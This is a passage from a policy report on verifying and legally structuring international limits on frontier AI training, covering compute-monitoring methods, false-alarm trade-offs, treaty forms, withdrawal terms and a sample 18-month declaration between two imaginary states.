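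With this design, neither side has to trust the other's processors. Optical splitters, which divide the light in a cable, let the operator see exactly what the inspectors receive. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The gateway would make it hard to get the results of a secret computation out, though it would not stop the computation itself. It would also need guards or cameras to make sure that no other cable or transmitter carried data out of the building.

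*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* combines network taps and repeated computations with wiping the machines' memory, so that nothing hidden can survive from one check to the next. To confirm that a machine has wiped its memory, inspectors make it fill the memory with values it cannot quickly recalculate, then request a random sample of them. Based on engineers' tests of this method on Nvidia hardware, samdorey estimates in *Memory Wipes* that one tray of a newer Nvidia system would take about 43 minutes, or more than 24 hours if the disks were included. Few companies would accept losing a day's work at each check, so the method may require data centres that keep their disks separate.

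States could also restrict what a data centre can do. Chips training a model together have to exchange large updates, whereas chips running a model to answer questions mostly send text. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests replacing the cables between server racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, with connections that carry 100 megabytes a second. An update of one terabyte would then take almost three hours instead of 2.5 seconds. The restriction would be less effective if developers learned to train with much less communication, which Scher and Thiergart consider likely.

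New security features inside chips would give the most detailed view of what the chips are computing, but they would also take the longest to arrive, because manufacturers would need several years to design them and produce enough chips, according to Harack and colleagues. A suspicious state still could not examine the whole structure of a finished chip without destroying it. Some chips already have "confidential computing" features, which can prove what program is running without revealing the data, but states do not yet know whether these would withstand attack by a determined government.

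### Where the three main reports disagree

Much of this work builds on three long reports, published between November 2024 and July 2025.

| | Scher and Thiergart | Harack and colleagues | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Literature and talks with experts, applied to three policy goals | Analysis of five families of agreement | Literature, 18 expert interviews and analysis of how to build each method |
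| Main assumptions | Governments strongly want an agreement, but some will try to cheat | Small sites can train large models, and rules may cover secret military uses | The rules concern thousands of chips running for months |
| Main finding | Access for inspectors can often replace missing technology | States could verify rules for data centres after a few years of serious work | Six largely independent methods could eventually confirm compliance |
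| Devices outside the chip | Less than two years to design and test one type | Perhaps only several months | No date, and a cheat could evade them until research advances |
| Checks that rely on staff | Likely to be effective | Quick to set up, but too unreliable to carry an agreement alone | Ready soonest, but of unclear effectiveness |

Their different assumptions explain much of the disagreement. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments want an agreement badly enough to accept foreign inspectors, which lets the two authors rely on visits where technology is missing. Harack and colleagues look for methods that even armies and intelligence agencies could accept, which makes confidential devices more important. Baker and colleagues avoid the problem of small sites by considering only large-scale computing, so their conclusions don't apply to a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, which a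 developer could break with about 320 chips.

All three reports conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale training. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share authors. Aaron Scher co-wrote the earliest report and contributed to the one by Harack and colleagues, and Miles Brundage contributed to both 2025 reports.

The 2026 work supports their view that devices outside the chip are promising, but provides little evidence of how long it would take to install them in thousands of servers. The Institute for Progress considers none of the technologies mature and estimates that barely 50 people work on them worldwide, even by an optimistic count. The estimate of several months therefore remains largely untested.

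Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including these three reports. They found that the proposals pay more attention to monitoring known chips than to finding hidden ones, although hidden sites are the problem most likely to defeat an agreement as fewer chips are needed. Progress on hidden sites may be harder, so they do not conclude that researchers should concentrate on them.

### False alarms and missed breaches

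Even a good detector can produce too many alarms to investigate. At Kimpson's rate of one false alarm every 8.8 hours, 32,000 chips with separate sensors would produce about 3,600 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when thousands of chips in one building triggered alarms together, as they would during a large training run. But an unusual permitted job might also trigger many alarms at once, and a developer could hide smaller amounts of training among the isolated alarms that inspectors ignored.

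Breaches may also be rare. Suppose one data centre in 1,000 is breaking the rules, and each of several checks catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of compliant sites. The table shows the results if the checks make their mistakes independently.

| Checks a site must fail before inspectors act | Innocent sites flagged | Chance of catching the violator | Chance that a flagged site is guilty |
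|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50 | 90% | 2% |
| Two | 2 or 3 | 81% | 24% |
| Three | Usually none | 73% | 85% |

If inspectors act after one failed check, they will nearly always accuse an innocent operator, but if they wait for three, they will miss more than a quarter of violators. The parties can reduce both problems by matching their response to the evidence. One failed check might lead to a written question, two to a visit within a week, and three to a formal complaint. How many missed breaches the parties can tolerate depends on how much a violator would gain.

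The checks also have to be independent of one another. Satellite images, foreign sales records and a defector's account are hard for one government to falsify together. Electricity records, camera footage and interviews with selected staff may all be under the host government's control, so clean results from all three could be little better evidence of compliance than a clean result from one.

### Whether inspection would serve espionage

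An inspector who reads a company's code to look for forbidden research could also copy its best ideas. A map of a data centre's network could help someone attack that network. Governments therefore have good reason to limit access, but they can also use the danger of espionage as an excuse to hide violations.

AI Frontiers replies that rivals can already steal most of these secrets. Employees change jobs and publish research, foreign intelligence services can bribe or threaten staff, and hackers can break into company networks. This is a fair argument that current secrecy is imperfect. But thieves have to find what they want without being caught, whereas whole-lab inspection would give a rival lawful, continuous access to almost everything. The country with the better methods would lose more from the exchange, so it might refuse.

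A government can reveal less if inspectors check quantities separately from content. Inspectors can count chips, check power use and look for undeclared cables without reading any code. When they need to examine a model or its training data, they could use the jointly trusted data centre that Harack and colleagues propose, which has yet to be built. Harack and colleagues also advise governments to keep AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced weapons, so that a later visit to one does not expose the other.

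Baker and colleagues warn that verification could also concentrate information and power. A body able to see every large computation, or to switch off chips remotely, would be a tempting target and dangerous if misused. They suggest exempting smaller computing projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### What a state can do before there is a treaty

A state can start by learning more about what others are building. The Institute for Progress wants American intelligence agencies to use satellites, human sources and chip supply records to estimate where rivals have large amounts of computing power. It also proposes that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls, keep a register of AI chips. Both measures would be useful even without a treaty, since the United States already tries to prevent chip smuggling.

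Governments can also pay for prototypes. Institute for Progress estimates that a modern AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and that an ideal cluster for testing verification equipment would cost perhaps tens of millions. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the Omaha data centre cost $9 billion. Institute for Progress proposes giving competing teams small clusters, having them sign mock agreements, and awarding prizes to those that cheat without being caught or prove that another team cheated. This would test devices against people trying to defeat them, which current experiments mostly do not do.

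In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits this Joint Verification Experiment with helping progress on arms control. Two rival countries could run a similar experiment for AI. Each would run a mix of permitted and forbidden jobs on a small cluster, and the other's engineers would try to tell them apart.

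Finally, a state can open some of its own sites. It might invite foreign engineers to count the chips in a public data centre and attach sensors to a few of them. The state would learn what inspections cost and what information they expose, and other governments could no longer say that nobody had shown how a visit would work. The visit would not prove that the state had no secret sites. Critics would also object that the state was giving away information for nothing, but it would give away little if it chose a centre that did no secret work and began with the number of chips and the power supply, which rivals can partly estimate from satellite images.

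A state has reason to take these steps even if its rivals do not, because each has some value on its own and none requires the state to slow its AI development. However, China may see methods first used to enforce export controls as instruments of American policy. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* presents the controls as a chance to test methods for later agreements. The Chinese government will find this argument more persuasive if the designs are public and Chinese engineers can try to break them.

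## Choosing the legal form, the duration and the next step

A state can open some of its own data centres to inspection without anyone else's agreement, but if it wants a rival to promise something in return, it has to choose a legal form. The form affects how soon the promise can take effect, who at home must approve it and how easily either side can withdraw.

### Six forms a promise can take

Governments could put the same words, such as a duty to report AI incidents, into any of these forms.

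| Form | Speed | Approval at home | Effect in international law | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint political statement | Days to months | The leader's consent | None | At any time, at some cost in reputation |
| Parallel unilateral declarations | Days | Usually the leader's consent | Binding if public, clear and meant to bind | Possible, but not arbitrarily |
| Executive agreement | Weeks to months | In the United States, the president alone or a majority in both houses of Congress | Binding | As the text provides |
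| Treaty | One to many years | In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate; in China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | Binding once in force | After notice, often of 3 to 12 months |
| Treaty applied provisionally | From signature, if the parties wish | Depends on each constitution | Binding from the agreed date | Quickly, by announcing that the state will not ratify |
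| Security Council resolution | Days, if no permanent member objects | None | Binding on all UN members if the Council words it as a decision | No right to leave |

Political statements are popular partly because governments can make them without going through a legislature. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, notes that governments increasingly use non-binding measures as treaties become harder to conclude, and that in the United States such measures do not need approval from Congress. They are also easy to abandon. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a political commitment, so President Trump could leave it by announcement.

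In American usage, an "executive agreement" is an international agreement that the president concludes without the two-thirds Senate vote a treaty needs, but it binds the country just as firmly. Some of these agreements need a majority in both houses, as the launcher freeze of 1972 did. A 1961 statute requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any significant limit on American armed forces or armaments. Lawyers could argue either way about whether a cap on training commercial models counts as such a limit, especially if the armed forces use those models.

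A US president can usually withdraw alone from an agreement that a predecessor joined alone. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement by executive action in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. A treaty is harder to put in place and somewhat harder to leave. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, entered into force in 2011, ten months after it was signed, which is quick for a treaty. The Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999.

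The Security Council can move faster than any of these and reach every country. In September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on the United States, it ordered all states to stop financing terrorism. A similar resolution could require every state to investigate AI agents that attack others from its territory. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto, so the Council could not restrain any of them against its will, while the other 188 members would have to obey. Any of the five could also veto a repeal, so a resolution on AI would need an end date in its text.

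### How France bound itself by speaking in public

Until 1974, France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice, but France refused to appear. On 8 June 1974, while the case was pending, the French president's office announced that France would be able to move its tests underground after that summer's series. France also told New Zealand in a note that the summer tests would be the last in the atmosphere "in the normal course of events". On 25 July, President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing told a press conference that this round of atmospheric tests would be the last. In October, his defence minister said there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975, and agreed that he had left out the phrase "in the normal course of events".

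The International Court of Justice (1974) held that a state binds itself when it makes a public declaration and intends to be bound. Other states do not have to accept the declaration, reply to it or give anything in return, and a spoken promise counts as much as a written one. The Court disagreed with Australia's attorney-general, who had told the Senate that the French statements gave Australia nothing in legal terms. Reading the statements together, it found that France had made a legal undertaking to the whole world and had not kept "an arbitrary power of reconsideration". It decided by nine votes to six that Australia's claim no longer had any object.

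Four of the dissenting judges, including Onyeama and Dillard, objected in their *Joint Dissenting Opinion* that Australia's basic claim was for a declaration that the tests were illegal. *Word Made Law*, a commentary on the decision, argues that the Court chose not to confront the question of legality, and notes that nuclear powers might well have ignored a ruling against them. If the Court was looking for a way to avoid that question, it may have found an intention to be bound more readily than another court would.

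A later case supports that caution. The president of Mali had said in an interview that his government would accept a mediation commission's border even if it ran through his capital. In 1986, the Court found that this did not bind Mali, because Mali and its neighbour could have signed an ordinary agreement instead. The United States and China can also sign an agreement, so a court would probably hesitate to treat their leaders' remarks to journalists as binding.

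The International Law Commission (2006), a UN body of legal experts, drew up principles for such declarations. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can bind a state by virtue of their office, and other ministers may be able to within their own fields. The promise must be in "clear and specific terms", and any doubt about its scope favours a narrow reading. Under these principles, Treasury Secretary Bessent's remark that humans should always be involved in military decisions using AI probably created no duty, because he does not run the armed forces and "involved" is vague.

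The Commission also lists factors for judging whether a withdrawal is arbitrary: any terms in the declaration about revoking it, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have changed fundamentally. A government that wants to make a binding promise for a limited time should therefore include the end date and the grounds for leaving in the declaration itself, while one that wants no legal duty should say so.

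Precise wording also limits what other states can claim. In 1995, when France was about to resume underground tests in the Pacific, New Zealand asked the Court to reopen the case. The Court refused because its 1974 judgment had concerned only tests in the atmosphere. Similarly, a state that promised to stop "training" frontier models might remain free to improve existing ones by other means. Even a binding promise may never come before a judge, since neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's general jurisdiction. Such a promise is still useful in practice because other states can treat a breach as unlawful and respond with proportionate measures that would otherwise be unlawful.

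### Between signature and ratification

States often sign a treaty months or years before they ratify it. During that interval, Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties forbids a state that has signed to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless the state has made clear that it will not join. Suppose two states sign a treaty that will cap the size of AI training runs from January, and in December one of them lets a company rush through a run far above the cap. If the treaty's purpose was to prevent models that powerful from existing, the run would defeat it, but continuing to build data centres probably would not.

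Article 18 therefore offers some protection against a last-minute rush, but not enough to rely on. The parties should state in the text which activities nobody may start after signature.

Article 25 lets states apply a treaty, or part of it, provisionally before it enters into force. Unless the states agree otherwise, any of them can end provisional application for itself by telling the others that it does not intend to join. States could begin exchanging AI incident reports on the day they sign, while their legislatures debate a limit on training.

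A state can be held liable under a treaty that it has applied only provisionally. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and applied it provisionally, but never ratified it. In 2014, arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion under the treaty to shareholders of the oil company Yukos. A government should check which parts of an agreement its constitution allows it to apply before ratification, because a foreign partner may later hold it to the whole agreement.

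### Whether the promise should be law

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal set out the standard account of this choice in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). They define hard law as precise, legally binding obligations that an outside body interprets and applies. An arrangement becomes softer as any of these features weakens. The Call for Control of September 2026 is soft in every respect, since its signatories only make general requests and there is nobody to apply them. A political promise to report incidents within eight hours would be precise but not legally binding.

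Abbott and Snidal think states gain most from hard law when cheating would seriously harm the others and be hard to detect. A binding promise is more credible because breaking it has worse consequences, and a court or technical body can settle questions that the drafters missed. Soft law is easier to negotiate and leaves states more freedom. It also suits uncertain subjects, because governments can try out a rule before they know all its consequences.

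Frontier AI has both sets of features, so the theory does not give a simple answer. A state could gain a great deal by hiding a large training run, which favours hard law, but nobody knows which threshold will still make sense in two years, which favours soft law. Europe's recent experience illustrates the risk of legislating too early. *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia* (Haggard and McKinney, 2026) reports that the European Union postponed some duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027 because the standards and tools for checking compliance were not ready.

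However, soft rules can disappear when the government that made them leaves office. In *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, Liu (2026) describes how the Trump administration rescinded earlier executive orders on AI oversight and restructured the federal AI Safety Institute, shifting its focus from safety to security. Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack also argue in *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010) that powerful states with conflicting interests may use soft law to weaken existing hard law. For example, companies could cite a vague global statement about "responsible AI" to argue against Europe's stricter duties.

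The parties can reduce the conflict by treating each duty separately. Incident reporting is easy to comply with and possible to define, so they have little reason not to make it binding. A training limit could begin as a political commitment with exact figures and inspections, and become law after the parties have tested the figures. An exact political promise is likely to restrain a government more than a binding promise to "take appropriate measures", because other governments can tell when the exact promise has been broken.

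Lawyers outside government can also contribute to the international legal work that Koh and Walton consider urgent. Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, had earlier described one way to proceed when governments are stuck. According to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, he belongs to the Oxford Process, a group of experts that published statements on how international law applies to cyber operations. More than 100 leading specialists signed each statement, and the United Nations has since quoted the group's work. Koh reasons that because "you can't beat something with nothing," governments tend to accept legal norms that someone has firmly declared.

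The same method could clarify what states already owe each other over AI. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights. Lawyers could set out what this means for a government that learns an AI agent is attacking a foreign hospital from a data centre on its territory. Their statement would not itself be binding, and governments may ignore it when the stakes are high. It is most likely to help with reporting and investigation. A cap on training would be a new restriction, so states would have to agree to it.

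### Setting the term and the exits

A sunset clause ends a commitment on a set date unless the parties renew it. This makes the commitment easier to accept, but it also lets a party leave on that date without giving notice. The parties should therefore announce, several months before a training limit expires, whether they will renew it.

How many months depends on breakout time. Let B be the breakout time, counted from the day the limit stops applying to a departing state, and let R be the time the others need to prepare an answer, for instance by reassembling staff and chips. If the departing state keeps its promise until the notice period N has run out, the others have N + B in all. They are safe if

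N + B ≥ R, which means N ≥ R − B.

If B is four months and R is six, two months' notice is enough. But B shrinks as training methods improve. If B is mostly training time and training efficiency triples within a year, B falls to about 1.3 months and the parties need almost five months' notice. R may shrink too, but rehiring people takes as long as before.

A notice period protects only against a state that leaves openly. If a state cheats and the others discover it after a time D, they need D + R to be no more than B. If B is four months and R is six, they would be too late even if they discovered the cheating on the first day. They could shorten R by keeping their teams ready, though this might look like preparation to leave. They could also lengthen B by making it harder for anyone to restart.

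Scher and colleagues choose the second approach. Their draft has no end date and requires 12 months' notice to withdraw, compared with 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that time, the departing state must give up or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues also mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters. These terms fit an agreement meant to last for decades, but few governments would accept them for an 18-month trial.

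The wording of a notice clause also matters. In 1993, North Korea gave the three months' notice that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires for withdrawal, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. In 2003, it claimed that it needed only one more day to leave. A text on AI should say that a state which takes back its notice must give the full notice again before it can leave.

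If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention generally presumes that no party may withdraw. If the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies it, a party must give 12 months' notice, which is most of the life of an 18-month agreement. The convention also lets a party withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. Rapid AI progress is widely expected, so a government could hardly claim that it was unforeseen. The parties therefore have to specify which developments would justify changing or suspending the agreement.

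Reviews should be frequent enough to keep the limit effective as AI methods improve. Scher and colleagues propose a review conference every three years and concede that this may be too slow. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a fixed cap would allow 27 times as much effective compute by the first conference, although their proposed technical body could change the thresholds sooner. A short agreement can instead schedule the cap to fall at each review unless both sides agree on another figure. A party that wants a looser limit then has to persuade the other and cannot get one by delaying the talks. An event such as an AI attack on an essential service could also trigger tighter rules automatically while the parties investigate.

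The 2015 Security Council resolution on Iran used a default of this kind. If one of the parties complained of serious non-compliance, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure in August 2025. The sanctions returned as intended, though Russia and China disputed whether the three countries were entitled to use the procedure.

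Suspension needs equally clear terms. The Vienna Convention allows a state to suspend a treaty with another state that has seriously breached it, but the two may disagree about whether there was a breach. In 2023, Russia announced that it was suspending New START, which had no suspension clause. The United States called this legally invalid. Russia said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits, but inspections did not resume. An AI agreement could allow a state to suspend the training limit for a short, fixed period after it has asked questions and requested a visit. Incident reports and declarations would continue during the suspension.

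### How interim promises fail

An interim commitment can end before anything is ready to replace it. New START allowed only one extension, of up to five years. The parties used it in full in 2021, so the treaty had to expire in February 2026, whether or not they had negotiated a successor. A short AI agreement should allow at least one renewal, with a condition that keeps renewal from becoming routine.

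The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade had the opposite problem. Governments began applying its trade rules provisionally in 1948 while they waited for an International Trade Organization, which the US Congress never approved. The provisional arrangement lasted 47 years. It lowered tariffs substantially, so a long-lived substitute is not always a failure. But for most of that time, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. An AI commitment with such weak enforcement might last for decades without restraining the parties when it mattered.

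The pause in commercial whaling shows how an exemption can weaken a rule. The International Whaling Commission agreed on the pause in 1982 and promised to reconsider it by 1990, yet it is still in force. Japan kept killing whales under an exemption for scientific research. In 2014, the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's programme in the Antarctic did not qualify, and five years later Japan left the commission and resumed commercial whaling. AI developers could similarly use an exemption for safety research to continue work that an agreement was meant to pause.

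| Failure | Signs in an AI agreement | Terms that help |
|---|---|---|
| It lapses too early | Halfway through, nobody has drafted a successor; companies reserve chips for the week after the end date | An early decision on renewal; successor talks with a fixed starting date |
| It becomes a permanent substitute | The parties renew it without changes; spending on verification falls; ministers cite it as a reason not to negotiate | A limit on renewals unless the parties have published a draft of the next agreement |
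| It loses its content | Exempt training grows faster than published safety results; many runs stop just below the cap | A falling cap; a ceiling on exempt computing; yearly publication of both totals |

These signs are reasons for the parties to ask questions while there is still time to change the terms, but none of them proves bad faith. A company may reserve chips early because suppliers have long waiting lists, and safety research may take years to produce results.

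### From a first promise to a lasting regime

Scher and colleagues describe four stages that could lead from today's situation to their full agreement, and two later ones for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence. They call this a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation.

| Stage | Main steps | Where the United States and China stood in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
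| One | A joint declaration by both leaders; no first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on essential services; early work on tracking chips and on verification | Support for human control, in separate accounts |
| Two | A secure channel; yearly confidential disclosures about the most consequential systems; advance notice of major training runs | A channel agreed, with no public sign that it was working |
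| Three | Talks on limits; trials of ways to verify how chips are used; shared research facilities | Not begun |
| Four | The agreement takes effect | Not begun |

The two governments have already taken the stages out of order by agreeing on a channel before making a joint declaration, so the sequence is best read as a rough guide. Because it also has no dates, governments could stay at stage two for years and present the exchange of information as progress. They could guard against this by agreeing, at the start of each stage, on a date to begin talks on the next.

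Setting a deadline is not enough to get governments to agree. More than 300 prominent figures, including 11 former heads of state and ministers, supported the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the UN in September 2025. According to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, the call suggested that states draft red lines, scientists publish standards for checking them, and international forums endorse them by 2026, before treaty talks. The state texts of autumn 2026 contain no such red lines.

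Governments also have to decide how to divide the subject among agreements. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is an earlier version of the draft by Scher and colleagues. It says that different treaties would probably cover different parts of the subject. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas (2024) examine a framework convention as an alternative. States would first agree on general duties and a way of making decisions, then add detailed rules in separate agreements called protocols.

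The ozone agreements are the most successful example of this method. In March 1985, states adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which called for research and information sharing but did not require cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which would halve the use of the main chemicals by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. Every UN member eventually joined.

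Some features of the protocol would suit AI. Its members can tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote that binds all of them, without new ratification. Panels of experts reassess the science at least every four years. Members restrict trade in the chemicals with countries outside the protocol, which gave those countries a reason to join. Poorer members got ten extra years to comply and later received money to help them do so. An AI agreement could let its members lower a compute threshold by vote and offer safe models or computing time to countries that accept the agreement.

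The comparison is weaker on motive. Companies could develop and sell substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals, whereas a developer that gives up a more capable model has no obvious substitute. Also, no country expected the chemicals to give it military superiority. The climate negotiations used the same two-step method with much less success. States signed a framework convention in 1992, but the first protocol with binding cuts took effect only in 2005, without the United States.

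Even the ozone process would be slow for AI. The ozone protocol entered into force in January 1989, 45 months after countries signed the convention. If training efficiency tripled every year for that long, developers could do about 60 times as much with the same compute. A framework convention on AI would therefore need its first protocol, covering at least incident reporting, to take effect alongside the convention. An interim commitment could cover the most urgent limits while negotiators worked on the rest.

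### A sample commitment of 18 months

The sample below combines a binding duty to report incidents with a political commitment to limit training. In the United States, the reporting duty would be an executive agreement. If the more optimistic estimates are right, the duration is long enough for a first trial of devices that check what chips are doing. It is also short enough for doubtful governments to see the arrangement as an experiment.

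The limit falls at each review to offset a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency. Even a training run at the lowest limit would need about 22 megawatts for 90 days, roughly twice the smallest load that satellites can reliably detect. Negotiators would have to set the real figures after testing current models. The right to suspend is the weakest part, since a state could invent a suspicion and escape the limit in three weeks instead of five months. Publishing the reasons would make this embarrassing but would not prevent it.

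*Illustration only. States A and B are imaginary, and the figures are examples.*

Joint declaration on frontier AI, 1 March 2027 to 31 August 2028

1. Both heads of government publish this text on the same day, with the same definitions in both languages. Each state intends paragraph 2 to bind it in law. The rest is a political commitment.
2. From 1 March 2027, each state notifies the other within eight hours after a company or government laboratory on its territory first suspects that its AI system has entered a computer system in the other state without permission.
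3. By 1 June 2027, each state declares every data centre above 10 megawatts on its territory, with its number of chips and power supply.
4. By 1 August 2027, each state admits the other's engineers to two declared sites of the visitors' choice.
5. From 1 September 2027, if both states have carried out paragraphs 3 and 4 and have the legal power to stop a training run, neither allows anyone under its jurisdiction to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP in total. Visits continue every month.
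6. The limit falls to 7 × 10^25 FLOP on 1 January 2028 and to 5 × 10^25 FLOP on 1 May 2028, unless both states agree on other figures.
7. If an AI system run from either state disables an essential service abroad, both states halve the current limit for 30 days while they investigate.
8. A state that suspects a breach may ask for an explanation within 5 days and a visit within 10. If it still has doubts after 21 days, it may publish its reasons and suspend paragraph 5 for up to 60 days. The other state may then do the same. Paragraphs 2 and 3 continue.
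9. If a developer in a third country exceeds the limit, A and B meet within 14 days and may change or suspend the limit together.
10. Either state may leave paragraph 5 after 150 days' public notice, during which the limit and visits continue. Neither may leave paragraph 2 before 31 August 2028.
11. Talks on a successor begin by 1 September 2027. By 1 April 2028, each state announces whether it will renew this text. They may renew it once, for up to 12 months, and only if they have published a draft successor.
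12. Without renewal, paragraphs 3 to 9 end on 31 August 2028. Paragraph 2 continues until either state ends it with 30 days' notice.
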